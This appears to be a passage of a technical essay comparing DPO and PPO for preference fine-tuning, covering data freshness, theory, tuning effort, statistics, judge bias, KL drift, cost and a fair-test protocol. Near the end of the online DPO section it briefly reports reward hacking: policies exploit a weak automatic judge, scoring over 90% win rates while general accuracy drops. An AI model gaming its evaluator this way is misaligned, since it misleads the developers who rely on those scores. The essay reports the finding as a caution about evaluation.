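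Xu and colleagues repeated the test on SafeRLHF with Llama 2. Extra fine-tuning on safe answers from the dataset raised DPO's share of safe responses from 55.4% to 71.8%, while PPO's barely changed, from 99.5% to 99.6%. They conclude that DPO is more sensitive to the mismatch. But PPO had almost no room to improve on safety. It had more room on helpfulness, where the extra fine-tuning raised its score by 2.8 points and DPO's by 2.6, so PPO benefited just as much from a better-matched starting model.

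Fresh responses also can't replace missing comparisons, because PPO's reward model is trained only on the labelled pairs. When Xu and colleagues trained on only a helpfulness subset of Anthropic's dialogue data, PPO lost about 62% of its gain over the starting model and DPO lost about 86%.

### Holding the loss constant

DPO and PPO differ in too many ways for these experiments to isolate the effect of sampling. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues removed most of the differences by using the same loss for online and offline data. They used IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between the two log-ratios toward a fixed target instead of widening it without limit. Neither version used PPO, so its settings couldn't affect the result.

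An 11-billion-parameter model relabelled the response pairs in four preference datasets, in place of human judges. The offline version of IPO trained a policy directly on these pairs. The online version first trained a separate preference model on the same pairs. At each step, the current policy then generated two new responses, and the preference model was used to pick the better one. The policies and the preference model had 770 million parameters each. Both versions started from the same labels, so any advantage of the online version came from how it used them.

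Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and usually did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The gap was large for summarization and helpfulness, and smaller for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. For offline training, Tang and colleagues searched over three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths. They used a single configuration for online training, though earlier work had tuned it extensively on summarization.

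To test whether online training wins simply because it uses a wider range of responses, they saved every response the online policy had written and trained an offline policy on them. Using the responses in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. Shuffling them removed most of the advantage, except on Chatbot Arena, although a little shuffling did no harm. The benefit evidently depends on training with responses close to what the policy would write at that moment, and a varied collection is much less useful out of order.

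Offline training improved only slightly on the starting model even when both responses in each pair were very good ones from the finished online policy. It did better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. This fits Xu and colleagues' results on APPS, where pairs far from the model's own output hurt performance most.

Tang and colleagues also used the policies to rank the dataset's pairs. The offline policies were right 60–70% of the time and the online ones less than half the time, yet the online policies wrote better responses. The offline loss, like DPO's, can fall while both responses in a pair become less likely, which improves the policy's ranking without making it write anything like the preferred response.

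Online data still beat offline data on two of three datasets when the policy only imitated the better response in each pair, so the advantage wasn't limited to losses that compare two responses. The gap narrowed slowly as policies grew to 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. All the models belonged to the T5 family, which was already old in 2024, so the size of the gap may be different for newer models.

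### When fresh responses should help

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), who include four of the DPO paper's six authors, studied when sampling matters in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They compared training methods on simple decision problems, artificial language tasks and full-scale preference datasets, and found that on-policy sampling helps most when the reference model rarely writes the best responses. If it already writes them often, offline training can be enough.

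Suppose people want 20-word answers and the model usually writes about 100 words. Fixed pairs sampled from it might compare answers of 90 and 110 words, and training on them makes 90-word answers more likely. If the model then writes new answers, the next comparison might be between 70 and 90 words. Repeating this can bring the length down to 20 words, as long as the reward model still correctly scores the shorter answer higher.

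Tajwar and colleagues also found a benefit from actively lowering the probability of bad responses, which DPO and PPO both do but plain imitation of preferred responses doesn't. This benefit adds to the one from using fresh responses. DPO with fresh responses would have both, so on this account PPO would have no special advantage over it.

Song and colleagues (2024) approach the question through coverage, a measure of how well a dataset represents the responses a policy might write. Raheja and Pochhi define it in their survey through the quantity

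$$C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where μ is the distribution that produced the responses in the data. If a policy always gives an answer that makes up one in 1,000 of the dataset's responses, $C_\pi$ is 1,000. If the answer never appears there, $C_\pi$ is infinite. In the survey's account of Song and colleagues' theorem, offline methods such as DPO need a finite limit on this quantity for every possible policy to guarantee that they find the best one. Online methods such as PPO need it only for the best policy.

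In the three-response example, if the data came from the reference model, PPO's policy has a coverage value of 2, while the policy that puts 90% on $y_3$ has an infinite one. The data is therefore good enough for PPO's guarantee but not for DPO's.

Raheja and Pochhi say the difference arises because online methods can explore good responses missing from the data. That can't be the whole reason, because the theorem still requires the data to cover the best policy. In this setting, PPO has an advantage because its KL penalty discourages it from drifting toward unlabelled bad responses. Song and colleagues built a hybrid method, HyPO, that keeps DPO's fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh responses. These responses need no labels, so HyPO takes fewer resources than full online training.

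However, coverage doesn't explain the whole gap. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, offline training still did worse even though its shuffled dataset contained every response the online policy had learned from.

### When the two methods should learn different policies

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) compare DPO and RLHF theoretically in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They define RLHF as training a reward model and then finding the best policy for it. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimization, so PPO's settings play no part. Any remaining difference between the methods depends on whether the reward model is flexible enough to represent the true reward and whether the policy is flexible enough to represent the ideal policy.

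| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the ideal policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO do equally well |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well, and online DPO may not close the gap |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well |
| No | No | Either can win |

In the last case, if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards, RLHF and DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can beat both.

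The second row matters most for PPO, because a reward is often simpler than the policy that maximizes it. A policy must choose each token before the rest of the response is written, so it has to learn how good the likely continuations are, whereas a reward model only scores finished responses. For example, say a two-token response gets a reward of 1 if the second token is correct and 0 otherwise, with β equal to 1. The reference model gets the second token right 90% of the time after token A, but only 10% of the time after token B. The reward model needs to learn only which second tokens are correct. The ideal policy must also multiply the reference model's odds of starting with A by about 2.2, even though the reward doesn't depend directly on the first token.

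Shi and colleagues use a two-token problem of this kind to show that DPO can need more data. Suppose the reward on the first token could depend on $d$ features but depends on only $k$ of them. Because only $k$ features matter, a reward model's error can shrink roughly as $k\log d/n$ with $n$ preference pairs. The reward implied by a DPO policy also includes the value of later tokens, which can involve all $d$ features, so its error shrinks only as $d/n$. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the reward model's error is about 14 times smaller than DPO's, ignoring constants.

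That figure assumes an estimation method that searches for the few relevant features, which is generally too slow to use. For a practical method, Shi and colleagues prove only the slower rate $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. Their lower limit on DPO's error applies once $n$ reaches roughly $d^2$, or a million pairs here. At that size, the lower limit is 0.001 and the practical method's guaranteed error bound is about 0.008, so the theorem establishes no advantage for reward models trained with the practical method. Their experiment is better evidence. Using a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, they found that an ordinary reward model held up better than DPO's implicit reward as the number of safety pairs fell from 9,000 to 1,000.

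They also tested the table's predictions with the same small model, using another model's scores as the true reward. RLHF beat online DPO when they gave it the true reward and froze half of the policy's layers, but online DPO won when they weakened the reward model and trained the whole policy. But their theory assumes that online DPO gets fresh labels from the true preferences. In practice, a reward model usually supplies these labels, so online DPO learns from that model's errors, as PPO does.

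Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's 2023 win on sentiment to a weak reward model, but a weak reward model can't explain why DPO also beat the versions of PPO that received the true reward. Their theory implies that DPO can't beat PPO with the true reward under perfect optimization.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Swamy and colleagues offer a similar explanation for RLHF's advantage. As Shi and colleagues summarize it, Swamy's team first proves that RLHF and DPO tie when the reward model and the policy are equally flexible. The team then proposes that judging a response is often simpler than writing one, much as checking a sudoku solution is easier than finding one. Learning the reward first would then narrow the search for a good policy. Experiments with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model supported this idea, and online DPO improved little on ordinary DPO in those experiments.

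### Two disputes over what DPO estimates

Gopalan and colleagues (2026) titled their paper *Why DPO is a misspecified estimator and how to fix it*. In statistics, a misspecified model can't represent the process that produced the data, so fitting it gives only an approximation that depends on which examples are most common.

Suppose a policy must fit the same reward gap to two kinds of comparison. The true gap is 2 for the first kind and 0 for the second, where people are indifferent. The best fit is about 1.7 if 90% of the pairs are of the first kind and about 0.15 if only 10% are, even though people's preferences are the same in both cases. The mixture wouldn't matter with unlimited data and a policy flexible enough to fit both gaps. Fresh sampling shifts the mixture toward responses that the current policy writes, which may be the ones where accuracy matters most.

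Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, locate the problem in the reference model instead. They argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the ideal RLHF policy makes every preferred response more likely than its rejected partner. For a true reward gap $\Delta r$, this requires

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}>-\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

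If β is 0.1 and the reward gap is 0.3, the right-hand side is −3. A reference model that makes the rejected response 55 times as likely as the preferred one has a log-ratio of −4 and fails the condition. RLHF raises the log-ratio by 3, to −1, so the ideal policy still produces the rejected response 2.7 times as often as the preferred one.

Yet DPO has the same target in this case. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.3 means people choose the better response 57% of the time, and with enough labels the DPO loss is lowest when the log-ratio is exactly −1. The condition determines whether the ideal policy agrees with people about which response is better, not whether DPO and RLHF agree with each other, so the "only if" in Yang and colleagues' claim is too strong.

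Their practical warning is sounder. DPO's loss can fall while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability, and Yang and colleagues argue that shrinking gradients can keep it there. The weight on a pair's DPO gradient starts at 0.5. In the example above, it is still 0.40 when the policy gives both responses equal probability, so the policy shouldn't get stuck. With a reference log-ratio of −40, which is possible for long responses, the weight would have dropped to 0.02 by that point. A badly mismatched reference model can therefore make DPO slow to correct the policy, which is consistent with DPO's poor results from mismatched starting models.

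These theories and the controlled experiments suggest that DPO on fixed data is most likely to compete with PPO when the responses came from the starting model or a similar one, that model already writes good answers fairly often, and a reward model trained on the pairs would be unreliable. PPO seems the better choice when good answers are rare at first and easier to recognize than to write, provided that the reward is accurate and someone can tune the training.

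### Giving DPO fresh responses

If fixed data is DPO's main weakness, online DPO should remove most of that weakness. The Math500 and AlpacaEval results of Lanchantin and colleagues already suggested that it does. The researchers also tested math problems from the NuminaMath collection and open-ended requests from Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge. Some runs used semi-online DPO, in which the policy trains for several updates before generating new responses.

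| Training method | NuminaMath accuracy | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.9% | 27.8 |
| DPO on fixed responses | 36.4% | 38.2 |
| DPO, new responses every 100 updates | 39.3% | – |
| DPO, new responses every 10 updates | 39.4% | 43.0 |
| DPO, new responses every 5 updates | – | 49.8 |
| DPO, new responses every update | 39.6% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 38.8% | 54.3 |

On both mathematics and Arena-Hard, switching from fixed to fresh responses mattered more than the choice of loss. On mathematics, the switch gained 3.2 points, while online DPO and GRPO differed by only 0.8, and generating new responses every 100 updates worked nearly as well as generating them at every update. On Arena-Hard, the switch gained 12.2 points, while GRPO led online DPO by 3.9. With an older version of GPT-4 as the judge, online DPO led instead, 62.8 to 59.1.

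The fixed responses in this experiment came from the starting model, so they matched the model when training began. DPO still fell behind as the model moved away from those responses. But some of the gap on open-ended requests may have come from repetition, because the training set had 1,000 prompts and a full run of 1,500 updates would pass over them about 47 times. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the checkpoint that scored best on held-out prompts, which limits the damage from overfitting but doesn't give offline DPO any more data.

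They also changed the loss while keeping the fresh responses. On mathematics, they paired every correct answer with every incorrect one instead of choosing a single pair, then added the GRPO loss. Neither change made a substantial difference, which is further evidence that the loss mattered little once the data was fresh.

Online DPO gives up some of DPO's convenience because, like PPO, it has settings that can ruin a run. Refreshing the responses only every 100 updates made training too unstable on open-ended requests. On mathematics, the model's answers could become extremely short if the reference model stayed frozen, and updating the reference along with the policy reduced this risk. Training also diverged suddenly at times, until Lanchantin and colleagues changed an optimizer setting.

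Lanchantin and colleagues tested GRPO, which is only a partial substitute for PPO here because it has no value model. They also took one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. Noukhovitch and colleagues did test PPO, and found that PPO and online DPO each won on some tasks. Swamy and colleagues found that online DPO barely helped, which is harder to reconcile with the gains from fresh responses in other studies. Shi and colleagues' explanation is that the policy was too limited to represent the ideal one, a problem that new data can't fix.

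These results help separate the causes of PPO's 2024 wins. DPO's fixed data probably explains much of PPO's lead in Xu and colleagues' dialogue test, where iterative DPO closed more than half of the gap. On APPS, PPO's settings determined the ranking. Ivison and colleagues didn't give DPO fresh responses, so their results can't show which cause mattered on their benchmarks.

When a model chooses the fresh responses that DPO trains on, DPO can learn to exploit that model's mistakes, a problem long known from PPO. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO and different automatic judges. With a weak judge, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons against their starting models, according to that same judge, while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Stronger judges generally led to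 smaller gains in win rate and smaller drops in accuracy. A high win rate from the judge used in training is therefore weak evidence that online DPO has caught up with PPO.

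## How to check a comparison between DPO and PPO: tuning effort, sample size, judge and cost

A test can favor DPO or PPO when neither is the better method. The cause can be an unreliable judge, unequal tuning, chance, extra drift from the reference model or a larger computing budget. The 2023 DPO paper and the two 2024 papers give enough detail to check for most of these.

### Tuning effort

The simplest check is to count the settings that the researchers report trying for each method.

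| Test | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 2023 DPO paper | Four values of β | Four KL targets, three versions of PPO and a search of unknown size |
| Summarization, 2023 DPO paper | One setting | Unknown |
| Xu and colleagues | One learning rate, three values of β, several batch sizes | One learning rate, four values of β, several batch sizes, three changes to the implementation |
| Ivison and colleagues | Three learning rates, three values of β | One learning rate, four values of β, several batch sizes, up to three passes over the prompts |

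Xu and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for every DPO model, from 7-billion-parameter chat models to a 34-billion-parameter code model. They swept DPO's batch size and reported the best result, but they don't list the sizes they tried or say what data they used to choose the best one. They chose PPO checkpoints on validation data, and in the dialogue test they trained PPO for five epochs and DPO for two.

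Ivison and colleagues treated the methods more evenly. They tested DPO with β at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸, for up to nine combinations. The middle value worked best in both cases, so the best setting probably isn't far outside the range. But neighboring values differ by a factor of ten, and a better one could lie between them. *Pre-DPO* (2025), which proposes a different reference model for DPO, used a finer search. It tried seven values of β, then four more learning rates with each of the best two, for 15 runs in all.

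Whether a coarse search matters depends on how sensitive DPO is to its hyperparameters. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and β together on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They rated the results with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the best of 16 settings scored about 295 points above the worst, so it would win about 84.5% of comparisons between them. DPO's gain over the starting model was 176 points, and the worst settings made the model worse than it was before DPO.

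On the same scale, PPO's 45–29 lead over DPO among Xu and colleagues' human raters is about 76 points. The models and tasks differ, but a poorly chosen learning rate could plausibly create a gap that large.

The best learning rate also depends on the measure. The 4-billion-parameter model did best on chat tests with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, and on fixed benchmarks such as math problems with one of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Ivison and colleagues relied mostly on fixed benchmarks and tried no learning rates between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, so they may have missed a better one for DPO, although the best value also changes with model size and data.

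Settings also transferred badly between datasets. The setting that Mahadik and colleagues found best on one preference dataset was the worst of the nine they tested on UltraFeedback, at both 8 and 14 billion parameters. Ivison and colleagues chose their settings on UltraFeedback and the Helpful and Harmless data, then used them on three other datasets. If this had hurt DPO more than PPO, PPO's average lead should be larger on those three. It is 0.70 points there and 0.65 on the two used for tuning, so there is no sign of such a bias.

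Researchers can also choose poor settings for DPO if they go by its loss on held-out pairs. In Mahadik and colleagues' runs, the setting with the lowest loss was on average about halfway between the best and the worst in overall performance. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) explains part of the problem. The loss depends only on the product $\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. A run with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 3$ therefore has the same loss, 0.554, as a run with $\beta = 0.01$ and $\Delta = 30$, even though the second policy has moved much further from the reference model.

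β also affects how fast DPO learns. The gradient of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial\Delta}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta),$$

which equals −β/2 at the start of training. Under plain gradient descent, halving β therefore halves the first step, just as halving the learning rate would. Optimizers such as AdamW rescale each step and hide much of this effect until β is very small. Still, trying several values of β at one learning rate, as Xu and colleagues did, leaves most of the possible combinations untested.

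Some tasks are less sensitive. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found only modest differences between learning rates and between values of β. But the model only had to label whether two sentences mean the same thing, and it had already trained for nine epochs on correct labels. That left little for DPO to change, whereas a chatbot's answers can shift in many ways at once.

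Xu and colleagues may therefore have under-tuned DPO, much as the 2023 paper may have under-tuned PPO. This seems most likely for code, where DPO made the models worse, as the worst settings did in Mahadik and colleagues' tests. A different learning rate might have prevented this. On dialogue, changing β hardly affected DPO's score, but nobody tested the learning rate. Ivison and colleagues seem less likely to have under-tuned DPO, because they searched over both β and the learning rate and ended up with values that earlier projects had found to work.

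### Sample size and luck

A sign test shows whether chance alone could explain a lead in direct comparisons. It discards the ties and asks how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven. For $a$ wins against $b$, a good approximation is

$$z=\frac{|a-b|-1}{\sqrt{a+b}},$$

where a value above 1.96 means a two-sided p-value below 0.05. The table treats every verdict as independent and the percentages from Xu and colleagues' human raters as counts out of 100.

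| Comparison | Judge | Wins | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO against DPO, dialogue (2024) | GPT-4 | 42–30 | 0.20 |
| PPO against DPO, dialogue (2024) | People | 45–29 | 0.08 |
| PPO against iterative DPO, dialogue (2024) | GPT-4 | 36–28 | 0.38 |
| PPO against iterative DPO, dialogue (2024) | People | 38–33 | 0.64 |
| DPO against PPO, summarization (2023) | People | 158–114 | 0.01 |

GPT-4's 42–30 result in favor of PPO could easily be luck. The evidence that PPO beats iterative DPO is weaker still, because PPO led by only five points among human raters. PPO's advantage over ordinary DPO also nearly disappears when each is compared with the dataset's preferred replies. In GPT-4's judgments, PPO's answers beat those replies 57% of the time, and DPO's did so 55% of the time.

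The human verdicts for PPO may be stronger evidence than they appear in the table, because four people rated each pair of answers. If there were 100 pairs, PPO would lead by 180 ratings to 116. The four ratings of a pair aren't independent, because the raters saw the same two answers. If all the ratings were independent, p would fall to about 0.0003. With a correlation of 0.5 between ratings of the same pair, which is only a guess, p would be about 0.02.

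A similar correction weakens the 2023 result. The DPO paper assigned two people to each of 150 pairs of summaries, so its 272 judgments cover at most 150 pairs. The two people agreed 65% of the time, compared with the 51% expected by chance, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between their judgments. Adjusting for this correlation reduces the 272 judgments to the equivalent of about 217 independent ones and raises p from 0.01 to about 0.02. Each volunteer judged 25 pairs, so only 11 people made the judgments, all of them students, recent graduates or visitors at Stanford. If several of them preferred short summaries, the uncertainty would be larger still.

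Human judges preferred DPO on summarization and PPO on dialogue, and the evidence for the two results is about equally strong. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and models were different.

None of these p-values accounts for random variation between training runs. Each comparison used one trained model per method, and a different random seed might have produced a better or worse model. Testing on more prompts would measure the gap between two particular models more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the gap would remain after retraining.

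Ivison and colleagues' five datasets give a little more information, because each required a new pair of models. PPO led by 0.6, 1.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2 points. The mean is 0.68 and the standard deviation 0.51, so

$$t=\frac{0.68}{0.51/\sqrt5}\approx3.0,$$

which gives a two-sided p of about 0.04. This fits the paper's statement that PPO's improvement was significant at the 5% level. The result is fragile, though. Leaving out UltraFeedback raises p to about 0.11. All ten models also came from one starting model and took the same benchmarks, so the test can't show whether PPO would lead with a different starting model.

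The paper reports two averages for PPO on UltraFeedback, 62.2 and 61.7, and this half-point gap is its only clue to how much repeated runs vary. The caption for the second average describes the "same experiment setup" but doesn't state whether the team trained the model again. A second training run is the obvious explanation, but the team might have repeated only the evaluation, some of which involves random sampling.

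If these were separate runs, they suggest a standard deviation of about 0.35 points for a single run, and so about 0.5 for the gap between one DPO run and one PPO run. Two runs are far too few for a reliable estimate. But the five gaps vary by almost exactly 0.5 too, so noise alone could explain why PPO led by 1.2 points on one dataset and 0.1 on another. The average lead is more reliable. Using 61.7 instead of 62.2 lowers it to 0.58 points and leaves p at about 0.04.

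### The judge

Changing GPT-4's prompt reversed the winner between DPO and PPO in the 2023 DPO paper's summarization test. Xu and colleagues reused that paper's dialogue prompt, which asks only which response is more helpful. Their dataset also covers harmlessness, so GPT-4 has to judge whether refusing a dangerous request counts as helpful.

The order of the answers also affected GPT-4's verdicts. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each pair twice, with the positions swapped, and recorded a tie if the verdicts conflicted. The prompt allowed only "A" or "B", so the 28 ties should all be pairs on which the verdict changed with the order. The 2023 paper put the answers in random order, which favors neither method but leaves such reversals in the win rates as noise.

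GPT-4 also made obvious mistakes. In an example from the 2023 paper, someone asks for 7 plus 2. The DPO model answers nine, then rambles about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 chose the dataset's preferred reply, "11", and described it as direct and accurate. A few such errors matter little in a large test, but they can affect a lead of 12 prompts in 100.

A judge's preference for long answers is a more systematic problem, as Huang and colleagues found with GPT-3.5. Xu and colleagues don't report the length of their models' answers, so length could account for part of PPO's lead on dialogue. Human raters also preferred PPO, but people can favor long answers too. PPO still led when Ivison and colleagues used the version of AlpacaEval 2 that corrects for length.

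That lead may also reflect GPT-4's preferences, since GPT-4 both labeled UltraFeedback and judges AlpacaEval 2. DPO and PPO used the same labels, but one method may have fitted those preferences more closely than the other. The safest check is to look at results that no language model judged. In Ivison and colleagues' tests, programs or answer keys scored coding and reasoning, where PPO led on average. Two trained classifiers scored TruthfulQA, where DPO led.

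A second judge can reveal biases specific to the first. Mahadik and colleagues scored the same responses with a Qwen model and a Gemma model, then compared the resulting rankings of nine DPO settings. The correlation between the rankings was 0.90 to 0.98 for trained models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, but −0.27 at 0.6 billion, perhaps because the responses at that size were too similar to tell apart. Human ratings are still needed even when two judges agree, because both can share a bias toward length or confident phrasing.

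### Distance from the reference model

A policy can earn more reward by drifting further from the reference model, so final scores alone can mislead. Suppose one method reaches a reward of 1.0 at a KL divergence of 5 and 1.4 at 10, while another reaches 1.2 at 5 and stops there. The first has the higher final reward, but the second gets more reward at the same KL divergence. The 2023 sentiment test accounted for this by plotting reward against KL. For summarization and dialogue, the 2023 paper reported only win rates, and neither 2024 paper reports the KL divergence of the models it compares.

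Giving both methods the same β doesn't solve the problem. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO, using plain gradient descent and five random seeds for each setting. A smaller β should allow more drift, and the KL divergence did rise from 0.54 to 0.83 per token when β fell from 0.01 to 0.002. But at β = 0.0005 the policy barely moved, because its gradients were too weak. Kruzhilov models this by assuming that training effectively stops once the gradient falls below a threshold $\tau$, which gives a final gap of

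$$\Delta^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\Big)\qquad\text{for }\beta>2\tau.$$

With $\tau$ at about 0.0006, the formula predicts no movement below β = 0.0012 and the largest gap near 0.0028. AdamW would shift these values, but the drift at a given β would still depend on the optimizer, learning rate and length of training. When PPO uses a moving reference model, as in Xu and colleagues' tests, even the KL penalty doesn't measure drift from the starting model.

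Researchers therefore have to measure the drift directly on responses sampled from each trained policy, with the starting model as the reference for both methods. They should report it per token as well as per response. At 0.05 per token, a 100-token answer has a KL divergence of 5 and a 200-token answer has 10, so a policy that writes longer answers can appear to have drifted further even when its drift per token is the same.

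Staying close to the reference model doesn't by itself make a model better. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives examples in which DPO drifted far from the reference model and showed signs of overfitting, while a variant called DPOP stayed closer but gave wrong answers. Comparing methods at equal KL matters most when the score comes from a learned reward model, as it did in Xu and colleagues' dialogue test, where PPO scored 0.718 and DPO 0.611. It matters less for code that has to pass tests, or for a broad set of benchmarks that would reveal much of the damage from excessive drift.

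### Cost

Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback in nine hours with DPO. PPO took three days, plus about ten hours to train the reward model, or about nine times as long in total. The difference in compute could be larger, because PPO ran on a pod of 256 TPU chips, while the DPO run may have used 128.

The batch-size experiments show how much of PPO's lead remains with less training time. The table compares each PPO run's score with the 61.0 that DPO reached in nine hours. Each PPO time includes an extra ten hours for the reward model.

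| PPO setup | Total hours | Average score | Lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 82 | 62.2 | 1.2 |
| Same setup, batch-size table | 70 | 61.7 | 0.7 |
| 256 prompts per batch, four responses each | 42 | 61.4 | 0.4 |
| 512 prompts per batch, one response each | 22 | 61.1 | 0.1 |

The fastest version of PPO still took more than twice as long as DPO and scored almost the same. Each result comes from a single run, and the differences between neighboring rows are within the likely noise, but the results give no reason to expect PPO to score higher than DPO when both get the same computing time.

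A comparison at equal training time would also let DPO use the time it saves. Nine DPO runs fit in the 82 hours needed for one PPO model, enough to cover the whole grid of three learning rates and three values of β. Training for longer is a poor use of that time. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), a second epoch on UltraFeedback lowered ordinary DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs from 71.2% to 68.4% and also lowered its RewardBench score. More labeled pairs or fresh responses would be better ways to use the time.

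*Tulu 3* (2024) compared PPO and DPO on computing time as well as scores. In a setup that hadn't been tuned, PPO's average score was about the same as DPO's or slightly lower. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about four hours on one, a 14-fold difference in machine time. The developers thought more tuning or computing might have improved PPO's results, but they used DPO for most of their preference training and kept PPO mainly for tasks where a program could check the answer. That choice made sense on a limited budget, though it doesn't show which method can reach the higher score.

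The gap looks much smaller in *TUR-DPO*, which measured the compute needed to reach a 65% win rate on the Helpful and Harmless data. DPO needed 48 GPU-hours and PPO needed 67. Measuring compute to a fixed target is a good design because it doesn't penalize a method for training longer than is useful. However, the figures may be unreliable, because the paper's carbon estimates for DPO and PPO are twice what its GPU-hours imply.

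A single total can also hide which parts of a study used the most resources. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), which compares methods that train on fresh responses, lists sampling, preference labels, generated tokens, elapsed time and optimizer steps separately, then compares checkpoints that used nearly the same number of GPU-hours. The total should also include evaluation, which used 3,395 of the 11,849 GPU-hours (29%) in Mahadik and colleagues' study.

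### A protocol for a fair test

1. Use the same starting model and the same labeled pairs for both methods. Choose the main measure in advance, and keep the prompts used for tuning separate from those used for the final test.
2. Add online DPO as a third method, trained on fresh responses that PPO's reward model has labeled. If it matches PPO, the advantage came from the fresh responses and not from PPO's update rule.
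3. Give each method the same tuning budget in GPU-hours, counting reward-model training and failed runs. Search the learning rate and β together, and widen the range if the best value is at its edge. To save time with DPO, train nine settings for 30% of a run and finish the best two, which costs about as much as four full runs. In Mahadik and colleagues' tests, rankings at that point had correlations of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ones.
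4. Repeat the best setting with about five random seeds per method, including a new reward model for each PPO run. If single runs really vary by 0.35 points, this gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.7.
5. Compare responses on at least 420 prompts, in both orders. With 28% ties, this gives an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 58%. Use two judges from different developers, neither of which labeled the training data, and have people rate a sample. Report response lengths and repeat the comparison on pairs of similar length.
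6. Save checkpoints throughout training. Plot their scores once against KL divergence from the starting model and once against total GPU-hours, so that readers can compare the methods at whatever drift or budget they can accept.
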